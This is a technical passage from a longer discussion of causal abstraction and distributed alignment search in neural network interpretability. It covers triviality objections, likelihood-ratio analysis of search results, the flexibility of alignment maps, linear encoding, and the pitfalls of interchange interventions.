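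Bishop, in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, contests this appeal to what a system would have done. Whether or not the objection holds for minds, causal abstraction needs such counterfactuals, because a causal abstraction claim is about what would happen under interventions.

Chalmers then shows that a cleverer mapping can meet his own objection. The mapping applies to any system with an input memory, which enters a different state for every sequence of inputs, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Such a system implements every finite-state automaton that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. His example is a device that outputs 0 whatever number it receives. With a dial and an input memory, the device also implements an automaton that works out whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 in either case.

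This is very close to Theorem 1. The input memory corresponds to injective layers, the right outputs to a network that solves its task, and the free grouping of physical states to an unrestricted alignment map. In both cases the system keeps enough information about its input for the mapping to add steps that the system never performs.

Chalmers's remedy was to require causal structure among parts. In his combinatorial state automaton, each state has several components, each component corresponds to its own region of the physical system, and the transitions must hold for all combinations of component values. The algorithms in Theorem 1 also have separate variables, and their matches hold under the recombinations that interchange interventions produce, even though many philosophers expected requirements like Chalmers's to stop the triviality arguments.

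The remedy does not block the theorem, partly because an alignment map lets each coordinate depend on the whole hidden state. Chalmers had foreseen that if an arbitrary global mapping may set each component's value, the system no longer has to work through the interaction of independent parts. His rule that each component must have its own region resembles constructive abstraction without an alignment map, and Sutter and colleagues prove no comparable result for that case. But the rule would also exclude trained networks that store a variable along a rotated direction. Chalmers himself suspected it was too strict, since a computer with virtual memory, for example, moves the same value between physical locations.

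The other reason is precision. Chalmers found that his remedy still admits some false implementations, in which every component records the previous values of all the components. A system with three components would triple in size at each step and be about 5 × 10^47 times larger after 100 steps, so it couldn't exist in practice. The proof of Theorem 1 similarly lets each coordinate identify the entire hidden state, but a real number can hold unlimited information, so the network doesn't have to grow. With finite precision, some of the growth returns, because swapping k variables from different sources can multiply the number of bits needed to identify a state by k + 1 at each layer where it happens. This growth is modest for an algorithm with a few variables in one or two layers.

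Chalmers requires a system to make the right transition however it came to be in its state, but the theorem guarantees this only for states that input-restricted interventions create. The theorem also doesn't apply to rocks, which neither solve the task nor keep a record of their inputs. But Putnam's mapping only redescribes what the rock was going to do anyway, whereas someone who had the alignment map could use it to change the network's output. That difference is the basis for Geiger, Harding and Icard's permissive account.

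Curtis-Trudel (2024) argues in *Computation in Context* that implementation claims can avoid vacuity without a ban on contrived mappings. On his view, even if every system implements every computation, the claim that a system implements a particular one can still be substantive relative to a way of regarding the system that the context makes salient. For a neural network, the nearest equivalent is fixing the class of maps before the experiment, so that the search for a match can fail.

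### How much a successful search is worth

One can put the evidential weight of a result into numbers as a likelihood ratio:

L = P(result | claim true) / P(result | claim false).

By Bayes' theorem, the odds on the claim after the result are L times the odds before it. For example, a probability of 20 percent means odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25.

Suppose a search for an alignment map succeeded, where success was defined beforehand as, say, an IIA above 95 percent on held-out interventions. All the probabilities below are invented, and the claim has a prior probability of 20 percent in each row.

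| Search | Succeeds if true | Succeeds if false | L of success | Claim after success | L of failure | Claim after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 20% | 1 | 20% |
| Selective | 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 | 75% | 0.42 | 9.5% |
| Very flexible | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.09 | 21% | 0.20 | 4.8% |

The indiscriminate search succeeds 90 percent of the time whether or not the claim is true, so neither success nor failure changes the odds. For the selective search, success multiplies the odds by 0.60 / 0.05 = 12, raising them from 0.25 to 3, a probability of 75 percent. Failure multiplies them by 0.40 / 0.95 = 0.42. The claim becomes less likely but is still plausible, because the search misses a true claim 40 percent of the time, perhaps by looking in the wrong layer or assigning too few coordinates. For the very flexible search, success barely changes the odds, but failure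 cuts them to a fifth of their prior value.

Where the theorem's assumptions hold, a perfect map exists with probability 1 whether or not the network runs the algorithm in any stricter sense. The existence of a map therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a failed search doesn't count against it. But a search within a restricted class, with limited data, may succeed or fail, and the theorem doesn't determine how often it succeeds when the claim is false. Dismissing a 100 percent IIA from a rotation therefore requires evidence about how often rotations reach that score when the claim is false, not just a citation of Theorem 1.

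Sutter and colleagues' experiments provide some of that evidence for flexible maps. They used reversible neural networks as alignment maps and reached near-perfect IIA in all three layers of a trained equality network, both for the algorithm that computes two equalities and for one that computes only the first equality before the final answer. The same kind of map reached 100 percent on a language task in models with random weights. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe the maps as too hard for such networks to learn, but that holds only for the algorithm that stores the first object. This matters because a search that succeeds on random networks is likely to succeed even when the claim is false, so its success is weak evidence for the claim.

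Reporting the best of several runs also lowers L. With three independent attempts, the selective search succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.4³ = 0.94 if the claim is true and 1 − 0.95³ = 0.14 if it is false. L falls from 12 to about 6.6, and the claim's posterior probability is 62 percent instead of 75. Attempts on the same network are seldom independent, so the actual reduction in L is usually hard to calculate.

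The probability of success when the claim is false is also an average over the ways it can be false. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that if the claim is false, there is an 80 percent chance that the network runs a rival algorithm and a 20 percent chance that it has learned no algorithm at all. If the search succeeds 40 percent of the time in the first case and 5 percent in the second, the average is 33 percent. A search that succeeds 60 percent of the time on true claims then has a likelihood ratio of 1.8. An experimenter who tested the search only on random networks would have used the 5 percent figure and calculated a ratio of 12.

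### Which claim the experiment tests

The likelihood ratio depends on what would make the claim false, and the two sides disagree about that. If every invertible map is allowed, "this network implements this algorithm" is true whenever the theorem applies. There are then no false cases to compare a success with, so no experiment can make the claim more probable. Someone who allows every invertible map must test a different claim to learn from DAS, such as that the algorithm, read through one particular map, predicts the network's answers on new kinds of input.

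An experiment that assumes linear encoding jointly tests whether the network runs the algorithm and whether it encodes the algorithm's variables linearly. A failure doesn't show which of these assumptions is wrong. Suppose the prior probabilities are 20 percent that the network runs the algorithm with linear encoding, 10 percent that it runs it with non-linear encoding, and 70 percent that it doesn't run it. Suppose also that a linear search succeeds 60 percent of the time in the first case and 5 percent of the time in each of the others. After a failure, the probability that the network runs the algorithm with linear encoding falls to 9.5 percent, but the probability that it runs it with non-linear encoding rises slightly, to 11.3 percent. The probability that it runs the algorithm at all falls only from 30 to 21 percent.

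The disagreement is narrower in practice than the word "vacuous" suggests, since Sutter and colleagues also want generalisation to be central to causal abstraction. But a map can generalise without the algorithm explaining anything. Their maps for random language models worked on held-out sentences of the same kind, even though the models could not do the task unaided. The algorithm correctly predicted the models' outputs after a swap, but not without one.

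## How flexible the mapping may be

A search for an alignment can fail only if the experimenter limits the alignment map, and every limit relies on an assumption about how the network encodes information. Researchers mainly choose among four families of maps. The most restricted family uses only individual units, and the most flexible can apply almost any nonlinear transformation to the hidden state.

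### Four families of map

The identity map leaves the hidden state unchanged, so each variable must be assigned its own units. This suits the privileged bases hypothesis, under which individual neurons are the axes along which networks encode information. The experimenter chooses only which units to assign, and there are 12,870 ways to choose 8 of 16 units for one variable. Sutter and colleagues use a greedy search, which repeatedly adds the unit that most reduces the error. Such a search misses any variable that the network spreads over many shared units.

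DAS usually uses an orthogonal map, which rotates or reflects the hidden state and preserves all lengths and angles. This assumes that the variable occupies a linear subspace. When the map is orthogonal, the matrix Q in the formula for linear maps, h\* = h_base + Q (h_source − h_base), projects orthogonally onto a k-dimensional subspace. Rotating the axes within that subspace, or within the rest of the space, doesn't change Q, so the search only has to choose the subspace.

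Choosing a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional hidden state means setting k(d − k) free parameters. In almost any such subspace, the last d − k coordinates of each point are a linear function of the first k, and the matrix for that function has k(d − k) entries. A single direction in a 4,096-dimensional state has 4,095 free parameters, and an 8-dimensional subspace of a 16-unit layer has 64.

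Invertible linear maps can also stretch and shear the space, so the directions that an intervention ignores need not be perpendicular to those it changes. The experimenter chooses both sets, and the count for one variable doubles to 2k(d − k). With one coordinate, the intervention is

h\* = h_base + u ( v · (h_source − h_base) ), where v · u = 1.

Here v maps the difference between the two states to a number, and u is the direction in which the base moves. Under an orthogonal map, u and v are the same unit vector. If they can differ, v may align with a direction that separates the inputs while u points mostly along an unrelated direction that steers the output. *Parasite Features* (2026) calls this combination a parasite feature.

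There is still a case for allowing all invertible linear maps. Where only linear operations read and write the hidden state, one can multiply the state by any invertible matrix and undo the change in the neighbouring weights, leaving the network's behaviour the same. Perpendicular subspaces may no longer be perpendicular afterwards, so this can change the result of a search among orthogonal maps, but in principle not the result of a search among all invertible linear maps. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes the related point that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same.

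Reversible neural networks, or RevNets, can bend the space as well. Each layer splits the state into two halves, x and y, and computes

x′ = x + F(y), then y′ = y + G(x′).

F and G are small neural networks. They don't need to be invertible, because one can recover y = y′ − G(x′) and then x = x′ − F(y). Adding layers or widening F and G lets the map represent more complicated functions.

It takes little bending to defeat the two-bit example, for which no linear map works. That network's hidden state is (p, q), with p = a XOR b and q = a, and the output depends only on p. The algorithm stores a. Two reversible layers, which make four steps, are enough:

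1. Add 2q to p.
2. Add G(p) to q, where G takes the values 0, 1, 2, 1 at p = 0, 1, 2, 3.
3. Add F(q) to p, where F takes the values 0, 0, −3, −1 at q = 0, 1, 2, 3.
4. Subtract p from q.

| Input (a, b) | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0, 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 1, 0 | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
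| 1, 1 | (0, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 3) | (1, 3) | (1, 2) |

The final coordinates are b and 2a. Replacing the second coordinate with the source's value and then undoing the steps gives the hidden state that the network would have had with the source's a and the base's b, so the output is right on all 16 pairs. Unlike the construction in the proof, this map never puts the network in a hidden state that no input produces. But the last layer still ignores q, and the inverse map combines a and b into the new p.

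The number of parameters is only a rough guide to what a family of maps can fit. Adjusting ω alone can make the sign of sin(ωx) match any yes-or-no labelling of any number of suitably spaced points. The formula k(d − k), which counts the parameters needed to choose a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional hidden state, gives zero when k = d, even though copying the whole hidden state changes outputs. A direction is useful to the search only if the inputs vary along it or later layers respond to it, so what a map can do can differ greatly between two layers of equal width.

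### Flexible maps on small networks

Sutter and colleagues compared identity, orthogonal and reversible maps on the hierarchical equality task. Their network resembled the one in the original DAS experiments and was more than 99 percent accurate. They trained the maps on 1.28 million interventions, tested them on 10,000 others, and repeated the search with ten random seeds.

With orthogonal maps, IIA followed the earlier DAS pattern, dropping substantially by the third layer both for the algorithm that computes two equalities and for the one that computes only the left equality before the answer. With a ten-layer RevNet, however, IIA was close to its maximum in every layer. The third layer may still encode the equalities in a form that linear maps miss, or the RevNet may reconstruct them from whatever distinguishes the inputs, and IIA would be the same in both cases.

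Results on untrained networks make the second possibility hard to dismiss. For the algorithm with both equalities, the most complex map exceeded 80 percent IIA in the first layer of a randomly initialised network, in the best of five runs. As the network trained, simpler and simpler maps reached high scores. In the original DAS experiments, rotations did not raise the IIA of small untrained networks.

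The algorithm that stores the first object scored near 50 percent under all three kinds of map. This is weak evidence against the algorithm, since a larger map might have succeeded. As described earlier, Sutter and colleagues think their RevNet was too small. To recover the first object's identity, a map has to magnify the minute distances between inputs with the same answer. In the third layer, some alignment appeared during the first half of training and faded in the second, as one might expect if the network were gradually compressing information that the task doesn't require.

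A better test of discrimination uses networks whose algorithm is known in advance. Sutter and colleagues built one from the distributive law. The inputs are six vectors, and if E₁, E₂ and E₃ say whether the first, second and third pairs match, the task is to compute

(E₁ and E₂) or (E₂ and E₃), which equals E₂ and (E₁ or E₃).

The left-hand form stores two conjunctions, and the right-hand form stores E₂ and a disjunction. The researchers trained two networks so that interventions on fixed groups of units in the second layer matched the left-hand algorithm in one network and the right-hand algorithm in the other.

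| Algorithm trained into the network | IIA of that algorithm, identity or orthogonal map | IIA of the other algorithm, identity or orthogonal map | IIA with a RevNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-hand form | about 100% | about 75% | nearly equal for both |
| Right-hand form | about 100% | about 65% | about 100% for both |

The simple maps distinguish the right algorithm from the wrong one, but the RevNet doesn't. This is direct evidence that a RevNet's success can have almost no evidential weight. The result is weaker evidence for linear maps, because training had put the variables into separate units, where a linear map was bound to find them.

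### Flexible maps on language models

The second set of experiments used Pythia, a series of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. In the indirect object identification task, a prompt introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", so the correct continuation is "Juana". The algorithm records in its one inner variable whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. The score compares only the first tokens of the two names.

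Sutter and colleagues intervened at the middle layer of models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and assigned half of the hidden dimensions to the variable. Only the two larger models learn the task. Yet with a RevNet as the map, the algorithm perfectly matched the untrained versions of all four. The fully trained 31M and 70M models scored lower than their untrained versions, possibly because small models' hidden states concentrate in a few directions late in training, making the information harder to extract.

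In the 410M model, accuracy on the task began to rise only around training step 3,000. An eight-layer RevNet had near-perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including the first. A four-layer RevNet also had high IIA but dipped at step 1,000, and RevNets of one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training. The orthogonal map's IIA followed the model's accuracy most closely and approached a perfect score only in the fully trained model.

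Even the orthogonal map's IIA sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so Sutter and colleagues suspected that the map had itself learned part of the task. The map had ample capacity to do so, because choosing a 512-dimensional subspace of the 410M model's 1,024 dimensions involves 512 × 512 = 262,144 free parameters.

These results may seem to conflict with Theorem 1, which assumes that the network solves the task. The theorem needs this assumption because swapping an input with itself can't correct a wrong answer, but such pairs are rare in a test set. Suppose there are N equally likely inputs, the experimenter draws the base and source independently, and the network's accuracy is α. Identical pairs then make up 1/N of the total, and the network gets a share 1 − α of them wrong. On all other pairs, an unrestricted map may choose a state that gives the wanted answer if the theorem's other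 assumptions hold. The highest possible score is therefore

IIA = 1 − (1 − α) / N.

With a million sentences and 50 percent accuracy, the shortfall is one pair in two million. A network can therefore reach almost 100 percent IIA without meeting the theorem's definition of abstraction, so reports of IIA should always include the network's ordinary accuracy.

A flexible search can also miss a match because the map is not trained well enough. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map for the untrained 31M model, the error stayed flat between about 4,000 and 6,000 steps and then dropped suddenly, so an experimenter who stopped before the drop would have reported no match. For one of five 410M models trained from different seeds, they found no map that worked, even though the model had learned the task. They attributed this to poor training of the map.

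### Do networks encode features linearly?

Restricting the search to linear maps would be easy to defend if networks always encoded features linearly. If they don't, a linear search may miss a real variable, but a search flexible enough to find it may also find variables that the network doesn't use. In the distributive-law networks, for example, the linear IIA of the left-hand algorithm rose in the last two layers during ordinary training and then fell, while the IIA with RevNets stayed near 100 percent throughout. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the network may have moved to a non-linear encoding of the same variables. It may also have stopped computing them, and their data can't show which happened.

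*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all their features as linear directions, from a weak version, that they represent some features this way. The strong version has well-documented counterexamples. For instance, small recurrent networks can encode token positions as concentric shells. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls a similarly strong claim "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, though it finds abundant evidence that linear directions approximate some features well. The weak version can hardly be false, since one can always reply that a counterexample concerns some other feature.

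An experimenter can usefully ask whether the hypothesis holds for one feature at one location in one model, on a stated set of inputs. Lee and colleagues propose defining it this way and splitting it into two claims. The first is that a linear function of the hidden state predicts the feature to within a fixed error. The second, which DAS tests, is that the network uses this representation, so that changing it alters the output accordingly. Evidence that a model's last layer encodes gender linearly doesn't justify a linear map for an equality variable in its middle layers. The theoretical arguments for linear encoding mostly concern the last layer, whereas experiments find the clearest linear features in the middle ones.

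The answer can also depend on how one defines the variable. Researchers trained linear classifiers to read the board from the hidden states of a model that predicts Othello moves. The classifiers reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy when the labels were "black" and "white". With the labels "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99 percent in the fourth layer. A failed linear search may therefore mean the experimenter picked the wrong variable.

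Much of the recent evidence against linearity concerns curved features, which can still lie in a linear subspace. For example, language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year on circles, and a circle lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace. If a day corresponds to the point (cos θ, sin θ), copying both coordinates from the source transfers the day exactly, but copying only one generally doesn't. So an orthogonal map with k = 2 can handle a feature that no single direction captures. In August 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model.

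Curvature causes more trouble when two variables share a region of the space. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) examines curved representations that vary with a mean and a standard deviation. Its experiments trace one curve by varying the mean at a fixed standard deviation and another by varying the standard deviation at a fixed mean. Combining the two curves doesn't reproduce the model's states for other pairs of values, possibly because the two quantities interact non-linearly. A linear swap of one variable could then disturb the other. This is stronger evidence against linear maps, but it doesn't show that a non-linear map would isolate variables that the network uses separately.

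The strongest recent evidence that linear maps can handle curved features comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. Its DAS results, with subspaces of 8 dimensions for months and weekdays and 16 for hours and ordinary addition, indicated that the model does not compute the answer by rotating along its circle of months. Before one component of layer 18, swaps of the starting month or the offset had an IIA above 95 percent. Just after it, the IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points, and the IIA for the answer soon reached 100 percent. This change happens at the final token, where the circular arrangement of the answer appears only in layers 22 to 25.

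Feucht and colleagues concluded that the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. They tested this by copying hidden states between tasks. Putting the state from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to produce February. Copying in the other direction produced the predicted sum in over 60 percent of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. These transfers are better evidence than the IIA within each task, because the researchers had trained the subspaces on each task separately. The model does arrange numbers on circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, but the researchers could still locate the variables with linear subspaces. The model also arranges months on a circle, but that circle was a poor guide to the algorithm.

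There are also general reasons to expect networks to encode some features linearly. Networks consist largely of linear operations, which can easily read and change a linear feature. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) also proves that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons even if both encoding and reading are linear. Still, a linear map is not safe by default. Neuroscientists, who often fit linear maps from brain activity to models, have criticised them as both too flexible and too restrictive.

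### Remedies from the debate on probes

Interpretability researchers had already faced this problem with probes, which are classifiers that predict a variable from a network's hidden states. A powerful probe may itself compute the variable and so reveal little about the network. Interventions were meant to avoid this problem by testing whether the network uses the information. But a flexible alignment map can also do some of the computing when it decodes the swapped coordinates. Sutter and colleagues point to three remedies from the debate over probes that could apply here too, and note that the debate was never settled.

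John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019. In a control task, researchers give every word an arbitrary label, train the same kind of probe to predict the labels, and subtract that probe's accuracy from the accuracy on the real variable. For an alignment map, one could replace the algorithm's variable with an arbitrary one, train a second map of the same size, and compare the two IIAs. Aryaman Arora and colleagues applied a control of this kind to causal abstraction in 2024.

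Whether a map passes depends on the control. If every sentence in the Pythia experiment had its own random label, no map could predict the labels of unseen sentences, so the control would score at chance. The real algorithm scored 100 percent even on an untrained model, so its map would pass by a large margin. Random labels attached to names would be a harder control, because a map could memorise them and apply them to new sentences. A wrong algorithm as regular as the right one would be harder still. The method doesn't determine which control is fair or how large the gap in scores must be.

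Another approach, from Tiago Pimentel and colleagues (2020), is to report accuracy against complexity instead of a single score. An experimenter could plot IIA against the number of coordinates or RevNet layers and compare the curves of different networks. Sutter and colleagues' results for the 410M model already suggest such a curve, since the eight-layer RevNet had a near-perfect match throughout training, while those of one or two layers reached a perfect match only later. This means that training brought the hidden states into a form that simpler maps could match to the algorithm. But the ranking of maps by complexity can depend on whether one counts layers, coordinates or parameters, and no point on the curve separates the network's contribution from the map's. Sutter and colleagues similarly feel that the close fit between linear IIA and accuracy favours linear encoding, but admit that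 they can't turn this intuition into an argument.

Minimum description length, which Elena Voita and Ivan Titov brought to probing in 2020, appears to supply the missing exchange rate by measuring everything in bits. One adds the bits needed to specify the map to the bits needed to correct its predictions:

total = bits(φ) + Σ −log₂ p(correct output after each swap, given φ).

The preferred map is the one with the smallest total. The comparison below assumes 16 bits per parameter. All its numbers are invented except the 64 parameters of a rotation with k = 8 and d = 16.

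| | Rotation | RevNet |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 64 | 2,000 |
| Bits for the map | 1,024 | 32,000 |
| Bits per swap for the outputs | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Total for 10,000 swaps | 3,024 | 32,100 |
| Total for 1,000,000 swaps | 201,024 | 42,000 |

The rotation scores better with 10,000 swaps, and the RevNet with a million. A thousand inputs give a million pairs of base and source, whereas a probing dataset is limited to the labels someone has collected. The experimenter can therefore make the penalty for the map's complexity negligible by running more swaps. Variants that avoid counting parameters, by training on part of the data and predicting the next part, have the same problem, since the penalty for learning the map is also spread over more swaps.

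All three remedies measure the map's complexity, which is an imperfect guide to whether the network follows the algorithm. The map for the two-bit network needs only four short steps, yet it matches an algorithm that the network doesn't follow in any ordinary sense. A variable that a network does use might also be encoded in a way that takes far more steps to undo. The remedies are more useful for comparisons. An experimenter can choose the family of maps and the measure of complexity before the search, then report how simpler and more complex maps score on the same network, on rival algorithms and on controls.

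## Which components and which interventions to allow

Besides choosing the family of maps, an experimenter chooses where in the network to intervene, how many coordinates to give each variable, and which swaps to run. Some of these choices make an accidental match less likely, and a few also block the construction behind Theorem 1, which decodes mixed vectors to unused hidden states that happen to give the wanted answer.

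### Where to intervene, and on how much

An experimenter who runs DAS at every layer and token position of a 12-layer language model, with a 15-token prompt and four candidate values of k (the number of coordinates per variable), runs 720 searches. If each independently had a 1 percent chance of succeeding by accident, at least one would almost certainly succeed. A match at the best of many sites is therefore weaker evidence than a match at a site the experimenter named beforehand.

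A predicted pattern across layers is better evidence than a single peak, because it can fail in more ways. The layer-by-layer fall in IIA in the original DAS experiment was such a pattern. Restricting the search to one layer doesn't block the proof's construction, which is simplest when all the variables share a layer.

The choice of token position matters more. Intervening at one position leaves the other positions as the base input produced them, and later layers can still use them. In a model that processes tokens from left to right, the state at an early position depends only on the tokens so far, but the algorithm's answer may also depend on later ones. The decoded state would then have to give the right answer with every continuation of the prompt. Theorem 1's assumptions don't guarantee that such a state exists, so the construction can fail there. But Nikolaou and colleagues proved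 that the state at the last position identifies the whole prompt, so the construction works there if changing that one state can produce every answer.

If k is 0, a swap changes nothing and the network gives the base's answer. If k equals the width of the layer, the swap copies the source's entire state and the network gives the source's answer. For B1 in the equality circuit, either extreme agrees with the algorithm on 128 of the 256 pairs. But if the variable is the final answer, copying the entire state gives an IIA of 100 percent in any network that solves the task, whatever happens inside it. Anyone who reports a match with a large k should also report the score for copying the entire state. Flexible maps also score higher with a larger k, as Sutter and colleagues found when they used a one-layer RevNet on the equality network. But the proof still applies when k is small, because it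 needs only one coordinate for each variable.

Experimenters can also require different variables to occupy separate coordinates. Suppose B1 and B2 each get 8 coordinates in a layer of 16 units. If each variable has its own trained rotation, each search has 64 free parameters, and the two subspaces may overlap. With one rotation for both, B2's subspace must be everything perpendicular to B1's, so the same 64 parameters have to satisfy two sets of predictions, which makes an accidental match less likely. The maps in the proof already keep variables on separate coordinates, so this rule doesn't exclude them.

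The proof needs a spare coordinate in each layer to keep track of the base input. Assigning every coordinate to a variable can therefore block the proof if the algorithm later uses other parts of the base input. This assignment doesn't block the proof for the equality circuit, because that circuit's output depends only on B1 and B2.

### What each definition of abstraction requires

The loosest definition is the exact transformation, which Rubenstein and colleagues introduced in 2017. It consists of a function τ that translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a function ω that translates interventions. For every intervention I in a chosen set,

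τ(network under I) = algorithm under ω(I).

If one intervention extends another, its translation must also extend the other's translation. But the definition doesn't require each variable to have its own set of components.

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, show what this permits by relabelling two bits, x1 and x2, as y1 = x1 XOR x2 and y2 = x2. Setting x1 to 0 then means copying the current value of y2 into y1. The relabelled model is still an exact transformation of the original, because the interventions are relabelled along with the states. However, the operation on y1 is no longer a hard intervention, which would set y1 to a constant, and recovering x1 requires both y1 and y2. The relabelled equality circuit had the same peculiarity.

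Beckers and Halpern's strong abstraction removes the free choice of ω. An intervention on the network corresponds to one on the algorithm only if τ maps the states allowed by the first exactly onto the states allowed by the second. Every possible intervention on the algorithm must have a corresponding intervention on the network. Constructive abstraction also requires each of the algorithm's variables to have its own group of units, which alone determine its value. Distributed abstraction requires the same after an alignment map has re-expressed each layer. Every constructive abstraction is therefore also a distributed one, with the identity as its alignment map, and both kinds are strong.

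Each definition also has a weaker, input-restricted version.

| Definition | Where a variable may be | Interventions that must match | Does Theorem 1 guarantee it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact transformation | Anywhere, even mixed with others | Any chosen set | Yes, for input-restricted sets |
| Strong abstraction | Anywhere | All | No |
| Distributed abstraction | Its own coordinates after an invertible map | All | No |
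| Constructive abstraction | Its own units | All | No, and the two-bit network is a counterexample |
| Input-restricted distributed abstraction | Its own coordinates after an invertible map | Input-restricted only | Yes |
| Input-restricted linear abstraction | Its own coordinates after a linear map | Input-restricted only | No, and the two-bit network is a counterexample |

No linear map gave the two-bit network a perfect match. Leaving the units as they are is also a linear map, so the network rules out a general guarantee for constructive abstraction.

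Dropping the input restriction makes a definition very demanding. Even the hand-built equality network then fails the constructive definition. Suppose someone sets the two units for B1 to 0.001 and 0. If x3 = x4, then y = 0.00001, which counts as C = 0, so the first pair must be unequal. If x3 and x4 differ, then y is about 0.008, which still counts as C = 0 but requires the first pair to be equal. No value of B1 fits both results. The network does match the algorithm perfectly on values that inputs produce, and for most purposes that is the claim that matters.

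DAS experiments with rotations test only part of input-restricted linear abstraction. They usually examine one layer at a time and a sample of swaps, with values from ordinary runs. They also check only whether the network's output matches the high-level model's. As Sutter and colleagues point out, DAS mostly ignores the functions that are supposed to read each variable's value from its coordinates.

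### Single, joint and recursive interventions

A network can pass every test on single variables and fail when two variables change together. Suppose the task is a OR b, which is 1 if at least one of two bits is 1. The algorithm stores a in V and b in W, then outputs V OR W. The network's hidden state has three numbers, v = a, w = b and r = a OR b. From these it computes

y = v + w − 2 ReLU(v + w − 1 − r),

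and any positive y counts as 1. On all four inputs the ReLU term is 0, so the network in effect adds v and w. The table takes (0, 0) as the base.

| Intervention | Hidden state (v, w, r) | y | Network | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| V from a source with a = 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| W from a source with b = 1 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

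Single interventions on V or on W match the algorithm on all 16 pairs of base and source. Joint interventions, with a separate source for each variable, match in 60 of 64 cases. Pooling all 96 interventions would give an IIA of 96 percent, and the one kind of failure would look like noise, so it is better to report single and joint interventions separately. Joint interventions should also use different sources for different variables, because if the variables fill the whole layer and share a source, the swap just copies the source's state.

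Recursive interventions matter when one variable depends on another. Suppose a different algorithm for the same task stores a in V, computes U = V OR b in a later layer, and outputs U. In a recursive interchange intervention, the value for U comes from a run in which V had already been swapped.

A network could keep two copies of a in its first layer, with only one assigned to V. Normally the coordinate for U holds the answer. If the two copies disagree, that coordinate takes the value 2, and the later layers read the answer from a backup coordinate, which the network computes from b and the copy assigned to V. Single interventions on V therefore give the right output, because the backup uses the copy they change. Single interventions on U and joint interventions on both also give the right output, because ordinary sources never give U the value 2.

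In a run on (0, 0) with V set to 1, U has the value 2. Copying this value into another run on (0, 0) makes the later layers read that run's backup, which holds 0, although the algorithm predicts 1. Only the recursive intervention reveals that changing V doesn't change the coordinate for U in the way the algorithm predicts.

This network is contrived, but DAS as Sutter and colleagues define it would miss the fault, because it trains on single and joint interventions with values from ordinary runs. Adding joint and recursive interventions makes an accidental match harder when the family of maps is restricted. The construction in the proof still works, though, because it covers single, joint and recursive interventions.

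### Hidden states that no input produces

In the OR network, all three swaps in the table create off-distribution states, since no input gives r = 0 together with v = 1 or w = 1. The network still just adds v and w after either single swap, but after the joint swap its output depends on a ReLU term that is zero on every input. The joint swap therefore reveals a pathway that ordinary processing doesn't use.

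In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Satchel Grant and colleagues examine when such states arise and when they matter. They prove that swapping coordinates is guaranteed to avoid off-distribution states only if every value of each coordinate occurs naturally with every combination of the others. For example, suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. In the hand-built equality network, every value of the units for B1 occurs with every value of the units for B2, so swapping a whole pair of units is always safe. Variables that are correlated in the data don't have this property.

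Grant and colleagues measure divergence with the Earth Mover's Distance, the average distance the points of one cloud must move to turn it into another when the points are paired to minimize that average. They compared intervened states with natural ones and, as a baseline, natural states with other natural states. They tested three methods on language models: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing states with their reconstructions by a sparse autoencoder, and Boundless DAS. All three produced more divergence than the baseline. The researchers stress that this alone doesn't invalidate the methods.

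Divergence is harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect the later computation. If a weight matrix W sends a change v to zero, then W(h + v) = Wh, and the next layer receives the same input as before. More generally, a change is behaviourally null if the remaining layers give the same output with or without it. For instance, if later layers use only the sign of a coordinate, replacing a 2 with a 5 may create an unfamiliar combination of values, but the output stays the same. A behaviourally null change can still distort a layer in between, so whether it is harmless depends on the claim.

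The pernicious cases involve hidden pathways, which are inactive on natural states but influence the output after an intervention. Grant and colleagues construct a small circuit in which three ReLU units read a hidden state of four numbers, and a positive total across the units means class A. The A states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the B states are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), turns both B states into A. For the first B state, the total comes entirely from a unit that computes ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4), which is 0 on all four natural states. The intervention on that state therefore works through a unit that plays no part in how the circuit normally recognises A, even though the result seems to confirm a hypothesis about how it does so.

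They then move the altered state to the nearest weighted average of the A states. The class no longer flips, and they take this as confirmation that divergence caused the effect. However, the correction also undoes the flip of the second B state, because the midpoint of the two A states has a total of 0 and so doesn't count as A. That flip came from a unit that is active on a natural A state, so an experimenter who relied on this check would reject some effects that don't depend on a hidden pathway.

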